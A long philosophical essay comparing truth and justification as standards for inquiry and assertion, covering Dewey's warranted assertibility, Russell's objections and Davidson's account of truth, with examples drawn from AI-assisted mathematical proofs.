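# Truth or justification as the standard for inquiry and for what AI systems say

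## Truth, justification and three questions about them

Truth and justification are two standards by which people judge beliefs and statements. A claim is true when things are as it describes them. It is justified when someone has reasons or evidence that entitle them to hold or state it, whether or not it is true. The two usually coincide, since people gather evidence in order to get things right. But since the late nineteenth century a line of American philosophers, among them John Dewey (1859–1952) and Richard Rorty (1931–2007), has argued that justification can serve much or all of the purpose people assign to truth. Their critics reply that a reason for a belief is a reason for thinking it true, so truth is still needed. The dispute now matters in practice because AI systems make claims that their users cannot check, and somebody has to decide which standard those systems should meet.

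### How the two come apart

The usual starting point for truth is a schema:

"P" is true if and only if P.

Replacing P with a plain statement gives a truism. The standard example, from the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, is that "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. (Sentences about their own truth, such as "This sentence is false", cause problems for the schema, but nothing below depends on them.) The right-hand side of Tarski's example mentions snow and its colour but not anyone's beliefs, evidence or approval, so whether the statement is true depends on the snow.

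The corresponding schema for justification, "'P' is justified if and only if P", fails in both directions, as a recent episode in mathematics shows.

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how often the same distance can occur among n points in a plane. If the points lie in a row, one unit apart, n − 1 pairs are at distance one. A carefully scaled square grid does slightly better. For large n, its count exceeds n but stays below n raised to any fixed power above 1, such as n^1.01. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better than this. For eighty years nobody found one that did, and the conjecture became the consensus. According to *The Month AI Conquered Math*, by the blogger Alberto, an internal OpenAI model proved the consensus wrong in May 2026 by producing an infinite family of arrangements that beat the old record by a "polynomial improvement", meaning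 by a fixed power of n.

A mathematician who believed the conjecture in 2025 had decent reasons, because able people had looked hard for a counterexample and found none. Her belief was justified but false. If a crank had insisted that same year, on the strength of a dream, that Erdős was wrong, the crank's belief would have been true but unjustified.

How much justification is enough depends on what one wants to do with a claim. The mathematician had enough support for the conjecture to reasonably believe it, bet on it and choose her research projects by it, even though nobody had proved it. She would have needed a proof to publish it as a theorem.

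A more serious worry is that only new evidence showed that the old belief was false, so perhaps the episode only sets an older justification against a newer one and doesn't involve truth. That seems right as an account of how people found out. But the arrangements that refute Erdős are ways of placing points in a plane, and they were already possible before May 2026. Dewey would have disputed even this, because he thought a claim is neither true nor false until an inquiry has tested it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) explains. Anyone who finds that hard to accept about points in a plane already has a reason to distinguish truth from justification. There is also a formal argument for the distinction, based on how the word "not" works.

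### Three questions

Suppose the mathematician of 2025 told her students that Erdős was right. What made her statement false? Had eighty years of inquiry failed, or was it just unfinished? Did she do anything improper by telling them?

Truth and justification come up in three different debates. The first is about what truth is, or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general survey of the subject puts it, "what truths are, and what (if anything) makes them true". The second is about the goal of inquiry. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "Is the goal of scientific research to achieve truth?" separately from the question whether "is true" can be defined in other terms. The third is about the norm of assertion, which is the rule that determines whether a statement is proper to make, and the matching rule for belief. People who say they are for or against truth often don't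 specify which debate they have in mind.

Most theories of truth address the question of what truth is. According to the correspondence theory, a belief is true when it corresponds to reality, so the mathematician's statement was false because of facts about points and distances. Most people would say something close to this if pressed, but it is hard to explain what "corresponds" adds. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce (1839–1914) thought the theory was correct in name only and useless in practice, because it doesn't help an inquirer find true beliefs or understand why they are worth having.

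Pragmatic theories start from what people do when they call something true. For Peirce, the true opinion is the one that investigation would settle on if it went on long enough. William James (1842–1910) tied truth more closely to usefulness, calling it "only the expedient in the way of our thinking". An obvious objection is that some falsehoods are useful and some truths are not. Dewey preferred to speak of warranted assertibility, the standing a claim earns when a properly conducted inquiry settles the problem that prompted it. These views differ, but according to Diana Heney's article in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022), they share a method of exploring the part truth plays in assertion, belief and inquiry. That helps explain why the three debates are so easily mixed together in this tradition, where an account of what truth is tends to include an account of what inquirers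 are after.

Deflationism is the view that the schema, or something equally slight, is all there is to truth. On this view, "is true" is a device for endorsing and generalising, with no deeper property behind it. The device is useful in sentences such as "Everything the witness said is true", where a speaker endorses many claims without repeating them, and perhaps without knowing what they were. Correspondence theorists generally accept the schema too but, unlike deflationists, think it needs explaining.

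None of this settles what inquiry aims at or which rule governs assertion. Engel (2002) argues in *Truth* that people can seriously search for truth even if the notion is thin. In his view, a concept can have no hidden essence and still carry commitments, and the ordinary notion of truth includes the idea that truth is a norm of enquiry. He also observes that a sceptic about truth who has bought an antique wants to know, like anyone else, whether it is authentic. A person can want to know this without holding a correspondence theory of truth.

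Donald Davidson (1917–2003), another American philosopher, held the opposite combination of views, that truth is objective (it does not depend on what anyone believes or can show) but is not a goal. Another possible view is that inquiry aims at truth, while a speaker needs only good enough evidence. On that view, the mathematician's research had not yet reached its goal, but her remark to the students was proper. Someone who thinks that assertion requires truth will say that she broke the rule but should not be blamed for it.

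So "truth" can answer one question and "justification" another without contradiction. An argument that moves from one question to another needs an extra premise, and that premise is worth looking for whenever a philosopher claims to have shown that truth does not matter.

### Whose justification

Replacing truth with justification settles less than it seems to, because there are at least three things that "justification" can mean.

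Justification can mean a person's own reasons, and mathematical proof is the clearest example. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede describe proofs as giving reasons that do not rest on testimony, because in principle someone can check the argument without trusting anybody else. They also point out that in practice mathematicians constantly trust each other when they borrow tools from fields they do not know well.

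Justification to a community means meeting the standards by which a given audience accepts or rejects claims. These standards are social facts, and sometimes an institution writes them down. The Clay Mathematics Institute, for example, offers a million dollars for solving certain famous problems. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, its rules require a solution to appear in a qualifying outlet and win general acceptance among mathematicians, and at least two years must pass after publication before the institute considers a prize. The rules could not simply require a correct solution, because the institute would still need a way to tell whether a solution was correct. General acceptance after two years is a good test, but not an infallible one. Andrew Granville, a mathematician at the University of Montreal who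 spoke to Live Science for *Proof by intimidation*, suspects that even some of the better-known and more closely scrutinised human proofs have problems.

Finally, justification can mean what ideal inquirers, with all the evidence and unlimited time to think about it, would accept. Peirce's account of truth uses this sense. He at first described truth as the opinion "fated" to win the agreement of all who investigate. Later he described it as an ideal limit towards which endless investigation would carry scientific belief, and made clear that he did not mean any agreement people actually reach.

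A mathematician who has a sound proof but has shown it to no one has excellent reasons for her belief, but she has not justified it to her colleagues. A student who quotes a theorem from a textbook has only the community's backing and could not defend any line of the argument himself. The actual community found the consensus about Erdős's conjecture good enough to believe, but ideal inquirers would have rejected it.

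The more idealised the standard of justification, the smaller the gap between justification and truth. Peirce closes the gap by definition, but then nobody can confirm that a claim has met the standard, because nobody has reached the end of inquiry. Anyone can find out whether a claim meets an actual community's standard, but a claim that meets it can still be false. Choosing justification rather than truth is therefore a fairly modest position if justification means meeting Peirce's standard, but a radical one if it means satisfying whichever audience happens to be present.

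### The unreadable proof

Suppose an AI system asserts that a conjecture is true and gives a proof that is so long, or uses such unfamiliar steps, that no mathematician can follow it. Nobody has found an error in the proof, and there is no other known way to find out whether the conjecture is true.

Something close to this has happened. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers thin out along the number line. He had worked on it with Claude, the company's AI model, and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. In prose it would have run to about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

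The real case differs from the imagined one in two ways. First, machines quickly checked the real proof. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had passed it. Second, the real proof soon became readable. By 25 November, as Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports, a group at Anthropic had cut the code to about 76,000 lines, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo then laid out the basic argument in fifteen steps. In the imagined case, nobody provides such help. Whether a machine has checked the imagined proof is best treated as a detail to vary, because it matters a good deal.

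If the standard is truth, the system's assertion passes if the conjecture is true and fails if it is false, no matter how persuasive the proof is or whether it has a gap that nobody will ever find. The result doesn't depend on anyone being able to read the proof, but people trying to apply the standard can't tell whether the assertion passes without reading it, because the proof was their only way to check.

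Truth and justification can differ even in mathematics. A valid proof from true axioms guarantees its conclusion, but people have to work from what appears to be a valid proof, and that appearance has become less informative. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science that bad mathematicians used to give themselves away by writing badly, whereas AI-generated arguments, right or wrong, "will always look convincing".

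Holding the system to a standard of justification requires choosing among the senses above. If justification depends on the system's own reasons, the questions are whether the argument is valid and whether the system based its assertion on it. Whether a machine can have reasons at all is also disputed. If justification depends on what ideal inquirers would accept, a valid proof passes, because readers with endless patience would read it to the end.

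The question is hardest when the audience is mathematicians, because they do not agree on their standard. For most of the history of mathematics they did not need to. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, convincing people that a result is true and explaining why it is true were the same act, since only someone who followed the reasoning could check it. Lean separates the two. For the Lean and Mathlib communities, a successful machine check of the right statement is enough to certify a proof as correct. De Toffoli and Duede hold that proofs have needed to be intelligible and shareable to serve as justification, and a proof that no mathematician can follow is neither. If a machine has checked the imagined proof, then, it meets one community standard and fails another that many of the same people have followed. If no machine has checked it, mathematicians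 have to trust the system's claim that it is correct.

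## Warranted assertibility in Dewey, and Russell's objections

A community's standards can be loose, out of date or, as with the unreadable proof, in dispute. Dewey wanted a standard that did not rest on them. He thought that whether a claim is warranted depends on how the inquiry that led to it was carried out. He gave this theory its fullest form in *Logic* (Dewey 1938), developing ideas he had first published some forty years earlier. By "logic" he meant the study of inquiry in general. According to *Nagel's Lectures on Dewey's Logic*, an account of what the philosopher Ernest Nagel taught about the book, Dewey wrote it to help the social sciences progress as fast as the natural ones.

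### From a blur to a judgment

Dewey defined inquiry as "the controlled or directed transformation of an indeterminate situation" into one whose parts form a unified whole. The definition is easier to follow if one starts, as he did, from biology. An animal at ease in its surroundings gets hungry, searches for food and, if it finds some, is at ease again. Inquiry has the same shape, Dewey argued: a disturbance upsets a settled state, a search follows, and a successful search ends in a belief or an assertion. The thing that becomes unsettled is the whole situation, meaning the person and the surroundings together. (Short glosses of this term are risky. Brown, in *The Concept of “Situation” in John Dewey’s Logic and Philosophy of Science*, argues that scholars have misunderstood it ever since Dewey's own day.)

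One of Dewey's own examples comes from an earlier book. Dewey, in *How We Think* (1910), describes someone who notices a blur moving in the distance. With a few details filled in, the inquiry goes like this:

1. The situation becomes unsettled. A walker sees the blur and does not know whether to wait, wave or keep going.
2. She frames a problem. Her unease only becomes a question when she asks what the blur is and takes stock of what she can already see. *The Nature of Science* illustrates this stage with a broken air conditioner: someone wonders whether the fuse has blown, finds the switch in the "on" position, and so has a narrower problem than before.
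3. She forms hypotheses. Perhaps the blur is a man waving his arms, or a friend beckoning. To accept either at once, Dewey warned, would be to cut judgment short. As long as she treats it as a guess, it can tell her where to look.
4. She reasons about consequences. If a friend is beckoning, a closer look should show certain things, say a familiar coat and an arm that keeps sweeping inwards. A stranger chasing off a wasp would look different.
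5. She tests the hypothesis by doing something. She walks nearer, or shades her eyes. Dewey held that every inquiry makes some change in the surrounding conditions, and he counted even a turn of the head, because it alters how the observer stands to the things around her.
6. She reaches a judgment. The coat and the gesture are as predicted, so she concludes that it is her friend and goes over. If they are not, she returns to her hypotheses.

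The judgment that concludes an inquiry has warranted assertibility. The Dewey scholar Larry Hickman, quoted in González-Castán's *John Dewey* (2022), explains that "warranted" refers to a difficulty that someone has already overcome, and "assertibility" to similar future cases in which people can use the result. *Warranted Assertibility*, a short reference entry, similarly describes an assertion as warranted, relative to the circumstances, by its evidence and by how reliably it guides people afterwards.

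Dewey distinguished sharply between the judgment that ends the inquiry and the claims the walker tries out on the way, which he called propositions. At the third step, "That is a friend beckoning" is a proposition. It can be relevant or irrelevant to her problem, but she has not tested it yet, and Dewey counted such untested claims as neither true nor false. In his view, only the final judgment is true or false. This is a strange view, because the friend was standing in the field the whole time. Dewey accepted that such things exist before anyone inquires into them, writing that there is "of course, a natural world that exists independently of the organism". His restriction applies only to claims about that world.

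Warrant can also lapse. Dewey thought that no settlement is final, because each one creates some of the conditions for a new disturbance. People inquire with habits and concepts formed in the past, but the results they hope for lie in a future that may not resemble it. He therefore thought that fallibilism, Peirce's name for the view that any belief may turn out to be mistaken, follows from living in a changing world as well as from human weakness.

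### Earning warrant and winning acceptance

The walker's judgment is warranted because she looked carefully and what she found fitted the hypothesis, even though nobody else is there to approve it. Dewey required inquiries to be "publicly accessible and open to observation", so a companion could have repeated her steps, but the companion's approval would only be a sign that she had done them well.

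In 2025 the Erdős conjecture had consensus behind it but no proof, so the inquiry that prompted it was still open and the conjecture still served as a hypothesis to direct the search. In Dewey's terms, the community had accepted a claim that was not yet a settled judgment. He would say that the eighty years of inquiry discussed earlier were unfinished, not that they had failed.

Dewey thought that methods of inquiry should be judged by their results rather than by whether a community accepts them. In the *Logic* he compares them with methods of farming and surgery, some of which have turned out to work better than others. A whole profession can therefore be wrong about method. Dewey thought this had happened even in science, during periods when people observed and reasoned only within a fixed set of concepts, out of habit. Rorty, who borrowed a good deal from Dewey, later tied justification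 much more closely to its audience.

### Why "truth" nearly disappears

The *Logic* is 527 pages long, and its index has a single entry for "truth". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this entry refers to one footnote about Peirce and adds "See also assertibility".

In the footnote Dewey calls Peirce's definition of truth the best he knows from a logical point of view. He quotes an early version, which defines truth as the "fated" opinion and the real as what that opinion represents, and a later one, which defines truth as agreement with an ideal limit. Peirce added in the later version that a statement can agree with the limit partly through the "confession" of its own inaccuracy and one-sidedness, which he called an essential ingredient of truth. A measurement given with its margin of error is a simple example.

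Dewey had two reasons for saying so little else about truth. He came to believe that the words "truth" and "knowledge" had gathered so many philosophical associations that readers could no longer see their practical use. People heard "knowledge" and thought of certainty and permanence, neither of which inquiry provides. He also thought the words named nothing beyond the outcome of successful inquiry. He wrote that it is a truism to say inquiry aims at knowledge or truth, because whatever brings an inquiry to a satisfactory close is by definition knowledge.

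González-Castán points out that this definition does not match the footnote. No actual inquirer reaches Peirce's limit, whereas Dewey's inquiries close routinely, as when a walker recognises a friend or a mechanic gets an engine running, and each is supposed to yield truth as soon as it closes. A claim could therefore pass Dewey's test now and fail Peirce's in the long run. Dewey does not say which test he would give up, and whether he can answer his critics depends heavily on that choice.

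### Russell's objections

The most persistent of those critics was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell (1872–1970). He criticised Dewey's theory in 1939 and 1940, Dewey answered in 1941, and Russell (1945) replied with his best-known examples in *A History of Western Philosophy*. He admired Dewey and agreed with him about most things, so he regretted rejecting "the substitution of 'inquiry' for 'truth'" as the basic concept of logic.

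Russell held that a belief is a state of an organism, and that events outside the organism generally make it true or false. Someone coming downstairs who wrongly thinks he has reached the bottom gets a jolt, which reveals that his belief was false. But surprise is only a test, and sometimes nobody can apply it. Suppose a man walking in a thunderstorm tells himself that he is not at all likely to be struck, and lightning kills him before he can be surprised. Russell held that the man was wrong, even though he never found out.

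Russell therefore objected that Dewey separated beliefs from the facts that verify them. Suppose a general's aerial scouts report that the enemy is making certain moves, and he acts on their reports. By common sense, the reports are true if the enemy made those moves, even if the general goes on to lose. As Russell read him, Dewey could only call the reports satisfactory or unsatisfactory depending on how the battle went, so the general could not judge his scouts until it was over.

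The consequences look worse for claims about the past. An ordinary person who is asked whether he had coffee with breakfast tries to remember. Russell's imaginary disciple of Dewey has to run two experiments. He makes himself believe that he had coffee and observes the effects, then does the same with the belief that he did not, and picks the belief with the more satisfactory results. Russell was joking, but he had a serious worry that if warrant depends on future effects, people who can control the future can control what it is right to say about the past. Someone who dislikes the fact that Caesar crossed the Rubicon could, with enough power, arrange a society in which denying it has warranted assertibility. Russell thought that truth had helped keep people humble because it is largely outside human control. He thought that losing this check would feed an intoxication with power, which he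 called the greatest danger of the time.

Russell also doubted that Dewey could say what successful inquiry is without bringing truth back in. A drill sergeant turns recruits into a unified whole, and a bricklayer does the same with bricks, but neither is inquiring. If someone asks what order a shuffled pack of cards is in, sorting the cards and reporting the new order does not answer the question. Dewey could not solve this problem by adding that an inquirer is trying to find out some truth, because he defined truth in terms of inquiry. Appealing to good consequences would not help either, because the claim that the consequences were good would itself need testing by its own consequences, and so on without end.

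### Dewey's reply, and how much it answers

Dewey's *Propositions, Warranted Assertibility, and Truth* (1941) appeared four years before Russell's coffee and Rubicon examples, so readers have to infer what it implies for them.

Dewey's main complaint was that Russell had turned a doubtful situation into a private doubt, and the settling of the situation into relief from personal discomfort. Dewey said that an inquiry has to satisfy the conditions set by the problem. He also claimed that his was the only view that deserved to be called a correspondence theory of truth. In the usual version, a belief corresponds to reality in some way that nobody can inspect. Dewey took correspondence "in the operational sense", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, meaning that a judgment corresponds as a key answers to a lock, or a solution to the requirements of a problem. One can check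 this kind of correspondence by trying the judgment out, as one tries a key in a lock. Dewey had used a similar comparison, with the parts of a machine, thirty years earlier.

Russell's coffee experiment therefore fails as an objection to Dewey. A follower of Dewey who wants to know what he drank this morning would work out what he should expect to find if each hypothesis were true, such as a used cup, damp grounds in the bin, or a wife who remembers pouring the coffee. Then he would look. Given what he knows about kitchens, these are consequences of the coffee hypothesis. The disciple in Russell's example instead measures the consequences of believing the hypothesis, a step that Dewey's pattern of inquiry doesn't include.

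The case of the general also looks less troubling. He has two problems, finding the enemy and winning the battle. A pilot who flies over the enemy lines can settle where the enemy is before anyone fires a shot, and a defeat the next day does not change that answer. The same reasoning applies to the cards. The problem was to find the order in which they arrived, and sorting them does not solve it. The sergeant gives orders but is not testing a hypothesis. So Dewey did have the means to distinguish inquiry from other ways of imposing order, even if his one-sentence definition left them out.

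The lock-and-key analogy is less helpful when an inquiry reaches the wrong answer, because more than one key can open a lock. In 1923, after careful microscope work, the American zoologist Theophilus Painter concluded that humans have 48 chromosomes. Other biologists' counts seemed to confirm the figure, and it stood until 1956, when Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan used better methods and counted 46. By the standards of the 1920s, Painter's inquiry was competent and settled the question. The case raises the question of whether it was true in 1930 that people had 48 chromosomes.

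Dewey's official definition seems to require the answer yes, since truth belongs to the judgment that closes an inquiry and this one had closed. But the number of human chromosomes did not change in 1956. Dewey could reply that the inquiry had only seemed to close, but then no one can ever tell which judgments have warranted assertibility, and the term loses the practical advantage it was supposed to have over "truth". Or he could fall back on the Peirce footnote and count as true only what investigation would settle on in the long run. This gives the right answer about chromosomes, but it concedes that Painter's claim was warranted and not true, so warranted assertibility and truth are different. González-Castán raises essentially this difficulty. Many beliefs that people established with every guarantee available to them have turned out to be false, and Dewey, as a fallibilist, admitted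 that settled questions can reopen.

Russell's Rubicon objection survives for a related reason, but in a different form. A regime that bullies everyone into denying that Caesar crossed the river has produced acceptance, which Dewey never confused with warrant. Historians who could still follow the evidence would conclude that he crossed. But suppose the regime burns every record and forges replacements so skilfully that no honest historian, however careful, will ever detect it. Competent inquiry would then lead to the judgment that Caesar did not cross, even though he did. In his 1941 reply, Dewey does not explain how that judgment could be false, and the case of the man in the thunderstorm raises the same problem without any forgery.

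Dewey can partly answer the regress. In practice, people check whether they have solved a problem by carrying on and seeing whether trouble returns, and they stop checking when they have no particular reason to continue. This policy is sensible, and Russell could hardly object to it, since he also had to stop checking somewhere. But it leaves open what "solved" means. If a problem is solved only when the conditions it sets have in fact been met, then the inquirer can be wrong about whether it is solved, and Dewey is relying on something very like the ordinary notion of truth. If it is enough that the inquirer no longer feels any difficulty, then Russell was fair to describe Dewey's view in terms of satisfaction.

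### Did Dewey mean to replace truth?

Russell took Dewey to be substituting warranted assertibility for truth. Dewey said he was defining knowledge "in the honorific sense according to which only true beliefs are knowledge". González-Castán doubts that the difference matters much, since a definition can be substituted for the word it defines. He asks why a belief supported by well-conducted inquiry should already be true. The philosopher Ángel Faerna, whom he discusses, answers on Dewey's behalf that deciding which beliefs count as true knowledge is the same as deciding which beliefs inquiry entitles people to hold. González-Castán replies that "count as" is ambiguous. People do treat their best-supported beliefs as knowledge because they have nothing better to go on, but it does not follow that those beliefs are knowledge.

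Frápolli's *Truth in Pragmatism. Dewey and Brandom Face to Face* (2022) helps explain why truth and warranted assertibility are so easy to confuse. She argues that distinguishing them requires a third-person perspective, which the usual pragmatist accounts lack. In 1923, Painter could not have sorted his own warranted conclusions into true and false ones. For him, asking whether 48 was correct amounted to asking whether he had counted properly. Only someone else, or Painter himself looking back, could say that he had counted properly and still got the wrong number. Dewey described inquiry from the position of the person carrying it out, and from that position, replacing truth with warranted assertibility loses nothing.

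Philosophers still disagree about whether Dewey meant to replace truth with warranted assertibility. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine thought Dewey had avoided the word "true" and chosen to "limp along with warranted belief". Capps, who also wrote *Did Dewey Have a Theory of Truth?*, is more sympathetic and compares Dewey with Otto Neurath (1882–1945), an Austrian philosopher and social scientist who belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group that wanted to make philosophy scientific. In the same years as Dewey, Neurath was looking for an account of truth that relied neither on correspondence with reality nor on formal methods. The two men knew each other and exchanged letters. Capps argues that the comparison makes Dewey look more principled, and closer to the debates of his time, than he does in the usual account.

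The comparison makes it easier to believe that Dewey's silence about truth was deliberate. He had reasons to distrust the word, and at least one able contemporary was working along similar lines. Avoiding the word makes good sense as a policy for inquirers, because telling the walker to "find the truth" adds nothing to telling him to "go closer and look". Warranted assertibility is much weaker as an account of what truth is. Davidson later objected that Dewey had reduced truth to something people could be sure of reaching, and the chromosome count supports his objection. Biologists in 1956 needed a way to say that the old figure had been well supported but wrong, and warranted assertibility lets them say only that it had been well supported.

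## Truth as objective but not a goal in Davidson

The biologists of 1956 needed the notion of truth, which Davidson thought nobody could explain in terms of anything simpler. He also held that truth is objective, and concluded from this that people cannot aim at it.

### Why nobody can define truth

*The Folly of Trying to Define Truth* (Davidson, 1996) starts with Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks what makes holy things holy. Socrates rejects a list of examples. He also rejects the answer "dear to the gods", because even if the gods love all and only the holy things, they love them for being holy, so their love does not explain holiness. Philosophers have asked for the same kind of definition of truth, and Davidson thinks they were bound to fail. A definition explains a concept using clearer ones, but truth is among the most basic concepts people have, along with belief, cause and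 action, so no clearer concepts can define it. He adds that this does not make truth mysterious, since we can still say a good deal about how it relates to those other concepts.

Tarski looks like a counterexample, because in the 1930s he did define truth. A toy case shows what he achieved. Take a fragment of German that has only two sentences:

s is true in the fragment if and only if either s is "Schnee ist weiß" and snow is white, or s is "Gras ist grün" and grass is green.

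This gives the right result for both sentences, and the defining part does not use the word "true". Real languages contain infinitely many sentences, so no such list would be complete. Tarski therefore began with the parts of sentences, as Glanzberg explains in *The Concept of Truth*. Tarski specified what each name refers to and which things each predicate applies to, then added rules for building longer sentences with words like "not", "and" and "some". From these finitely many specifications and rules, one can derive the conditions under which each sentence of the language is true.

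But French needs its own definition. Someone who had memorized the German and French definitions could not use them to write a Finnish one unless she already knew what they were for. Tarski also proved that, on plausible assumptions, no single definition can cover every language. So he never says what his definitions have in common. Davidson answers that each one picks out the true sentences of its language, and that readers check this using the concept of truth they had before reading Tarski. In Davidson's view, Tarski used that concept to describe particular languages but did not define it.

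### Deflationism and justified assertion

Davidson had some sympathy for deflationists because he agreed that most grander theories of truth had failed. But many deflationists say that Tarski has told us all there is to know about truth, which can't be so if Davidson is right about Tarski. The British philosopher Paul Horwich tried to supply what was missing with a schema that mentions no particular language, "The proposition that p is true if and only if p." According to Horwich, anyone who accepts the uncontroversial instances of the schema has grasped the whole concept of truth.

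Davidson has two objections. One is that he does not understand the schema. In "The proposition that Socrates is wise is true if and only if Socrates is wise", the words "Socrates is wise" occur twice. The first time, they are part of a name for a proposition. The second time, they form an ordinary sentence, whose truth depends on whom "Socrates" names and what "wise" applies to. Horwich does not explain how the same words help to name the proposition. This objection is hard to take quite at face value, since people understand such sentences easily. Davidson wants a theory of how they do it, and a deflationist could fairly reply that everyone, not just deflationists, has to provide one.

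Davidson's other objection is about meaning. If truth is as slight a concept as Horwich thinks, people must be able to understand sentences without it. Horwich says that understanding a sentence is knowing when it is proper to assert it, but he allows that one condition for asserting it may be that it is true. Davidson replies that nobody can then understand the sentence without the concept of truth.

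Horwich could withdraw the concession and explain proper assertion in terms of evidence alone. Others had gone further and explained truth itself that way. Davidson mentions Michael Dummett, who appealed to justified assertability, and Hilary Putnam, who appealed to ideally justified assertability. In a 1990 paper quoted in Sandbothe's *Davidson and Rorty on Truth* (2003), Davidson refused to equate truth with either of these, with Dewey's warranted assertability, or with "what is accepted in the conversation of the right people". He complained that limiting truth to what people can find out "deprives truth of its role as an intersubjective standard".

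The chromosome count illustrates the complaint. If "true" meant "justified", Painter would have been right by his evidence and Tjio and Levan by theirs, and they would have had nothing to disagree about. They disagreed because both were answering the same question, how many chromosomes humans have.

Davidson also thought that justified assertion presupposes truth because, in the sense of justification that matters for understanding a sentence, people are justified in asserting it only if they believe it is true. He admitted that this was disputed and did not argue for it at length. Part of his case was that philosophers had some idea how to construct a theory of truth for a speaker, but "no serious idea" how to construct a theory of meaning from assertability. That is a good reason to work on a theory of truth, but it doesn't show that a theory of meaning based on assertability is impossible.

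Davidson held a correspondence theory of truth in 1969, as Glanzberg recounts, but later gave it up. A familiar objection to such theories is that nobody can step outside their beliefs to compare them with reality. By 1990 Davidson had decided that this objection was unsound, because correspondence theorists never claimed that anyone could. His own objection, as Sandbothe reports, was that he could find nothing for true sentences to correspond to. He accepted an argument, usually traced to the German logician Gottlob Frege, that if true sentences correspond to anything, they all correspond to the same thing, the universe as a whole. "Corresponds to reality" then adds nothing to "is true". So when Davidson calls truth objective, he means that evidence, agreement and usefulness do not make beliefs true, and he is not offering a theory of what does.

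### Belief, error and a second person

Instead of defining truth, Davidson wanted to show how it is connected with what people say and do. He modelled his approach on the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey's work on degrees of belief. Nobody can directly observe how strongly a person believes something, but Ramsey showed that if her preferences follow certain rules, an observer can work out from them both how strongly she believes various things and how much she wants them. Davidson hoped to do something similar with "true" by leaving the word undefined, setting out a theory of Tarski's kind for a speaker, and testing whether the theory fitted that speaker's behaviour.

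Quine imagined a linguist in the field with no dictionary or interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a local man says "Gavagai". She guesses that "Gavagai" is true if and only if there is a rabbit nearby, and waits for more rabbits to test this. Davidson pointed out that she can't begin unless she assumes that the man is mostly right about his surroundings. Otherwise, "Gavagai" could mean "There is a hat", and he could be mistaking rabbits for hats. Davidson called this assumption the principle of charity.

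To get from truth to meaning, Davidson's linguist needs a theory that gives the conditions under which each sentence is true. A list of true sentences is not enough, because two sentences can both be true but differ in meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the standard example of "snow is white" and "grass is green." The theory must also derive the truth conditions from a limited vocabulary, since speakers with finite minds understand sentences they have never heard before. A theory on which "Gavagai" is true if and only if grass is green would not explain why the man says it when rabbits go by.

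Belief is tied to truth in much the same way. A belief that there is a rabbit in the field is mistaken if there is no rabbit there. A state that could not be mistaken would be a reaction rather than a belief. Davidson went further and held that a creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of truth, which requires grasping that things may not be as it takes them to be. The walker who waves at someone she takes for a friend grasps this when she is surprised to find a stranger. A dog that barks up the wrong tree probably does not, and Davidson accepted the consequence that dogs, strictly speaking, have no beliefs. Many people will find that consequence unacceptable, but his claims about goals don't depend on it, because they require only the weaker claim that beliefs can be mistaken.

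Davidson thought that the idea of a mistake requires a second person. Suppose a creature on its own reacts to a passing rabbit. The reaction has a long chain of causes, including the rabbit, the light bouncing off it and the image on the creature's retina, and nothing singles out one of these as what the reaction is about. If the creature reacts in the same way to a cat the next day, it may have made a mistake, or it may have been reacting to small furry animals all along. Davidson called his solution triangulation:

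1. A rabbit runs past two people, and each of them reacts, say by pointing or by making a sound.
2. Each notices the other's reaction and recognises it as the one the other usually has on such occasions.
3. Each connects the other's reaction with what she herself can see.
4. The two chains of causes meet at the rabbit. Each person has her own retinal image, but the rabbit is common to both, so it is what their reactions are about.
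5. On another day one of them says "rabbit" and the other does not. They look again and see a cat. There is now a difference between how one of them took things to be and how they were.

In a 1991 essay, Davidson wrote that "it takes two to triangulate" (quoted in Price 2026, *On the Road with Rorty, Davidson, and Ramberg*) and called a "community of minds" the basis of knowledge and the measure of all things. The second person only helps to determine what the first is talking about, and the community does not decide what is true. For example, two people who see a stuffed rabbit in the grass at dusk may both say "rabbit" and be wrong.

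Price points out that triangulation only works between creatures who respond to their surroundings in similar ways. Davidson accepted this and wrote that people "could not learn from creatures very unlike ourselves". Price infers that the two people home in on something like the world as creatures with their senses perceive it. That seems right, so triangulation can't show that any intelligent being would use human concepts. But this is compatible with objectivity in Davidson's sense, because people's senses don't affect whether there is a rabbit in the field, even though they help explain why people have a word for rabbits.

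### Why truth is not a goal

Davidson gave his argument about goals in an essay called "Truth Rehabilitated", which he published in 2000. It can be set out in four lines:

1. Truth is objective. Whether a belief is true does not depend on whether the evidence supports it, whether other people share it or whether it is useful.
2. No mark distinguishes the justified beliefs that are true from the justified beliefs that are false.
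3. People can have something as a goal only if they could recognise it on reaching it.
4. So truth is not a goal.

The first premise helps to explain the second. A belief can fit the present evidence and still be false, so examining that evidence does not settle which beliefs are true. Painter could go over his slides as often as he liked, and "48" would still look like a true conclusion.

The second premise means that nobody can sort their true beliefs from their false ones. This is not scepticism, since Davidson thought that people know a great many things, and the principle of charity even led him to conclude that most of anyone's beliefs must be true. Similarly, a shopkeeper might know that nearly all the coins in her till are genuine and still be unable to pick out the few good forgeries.

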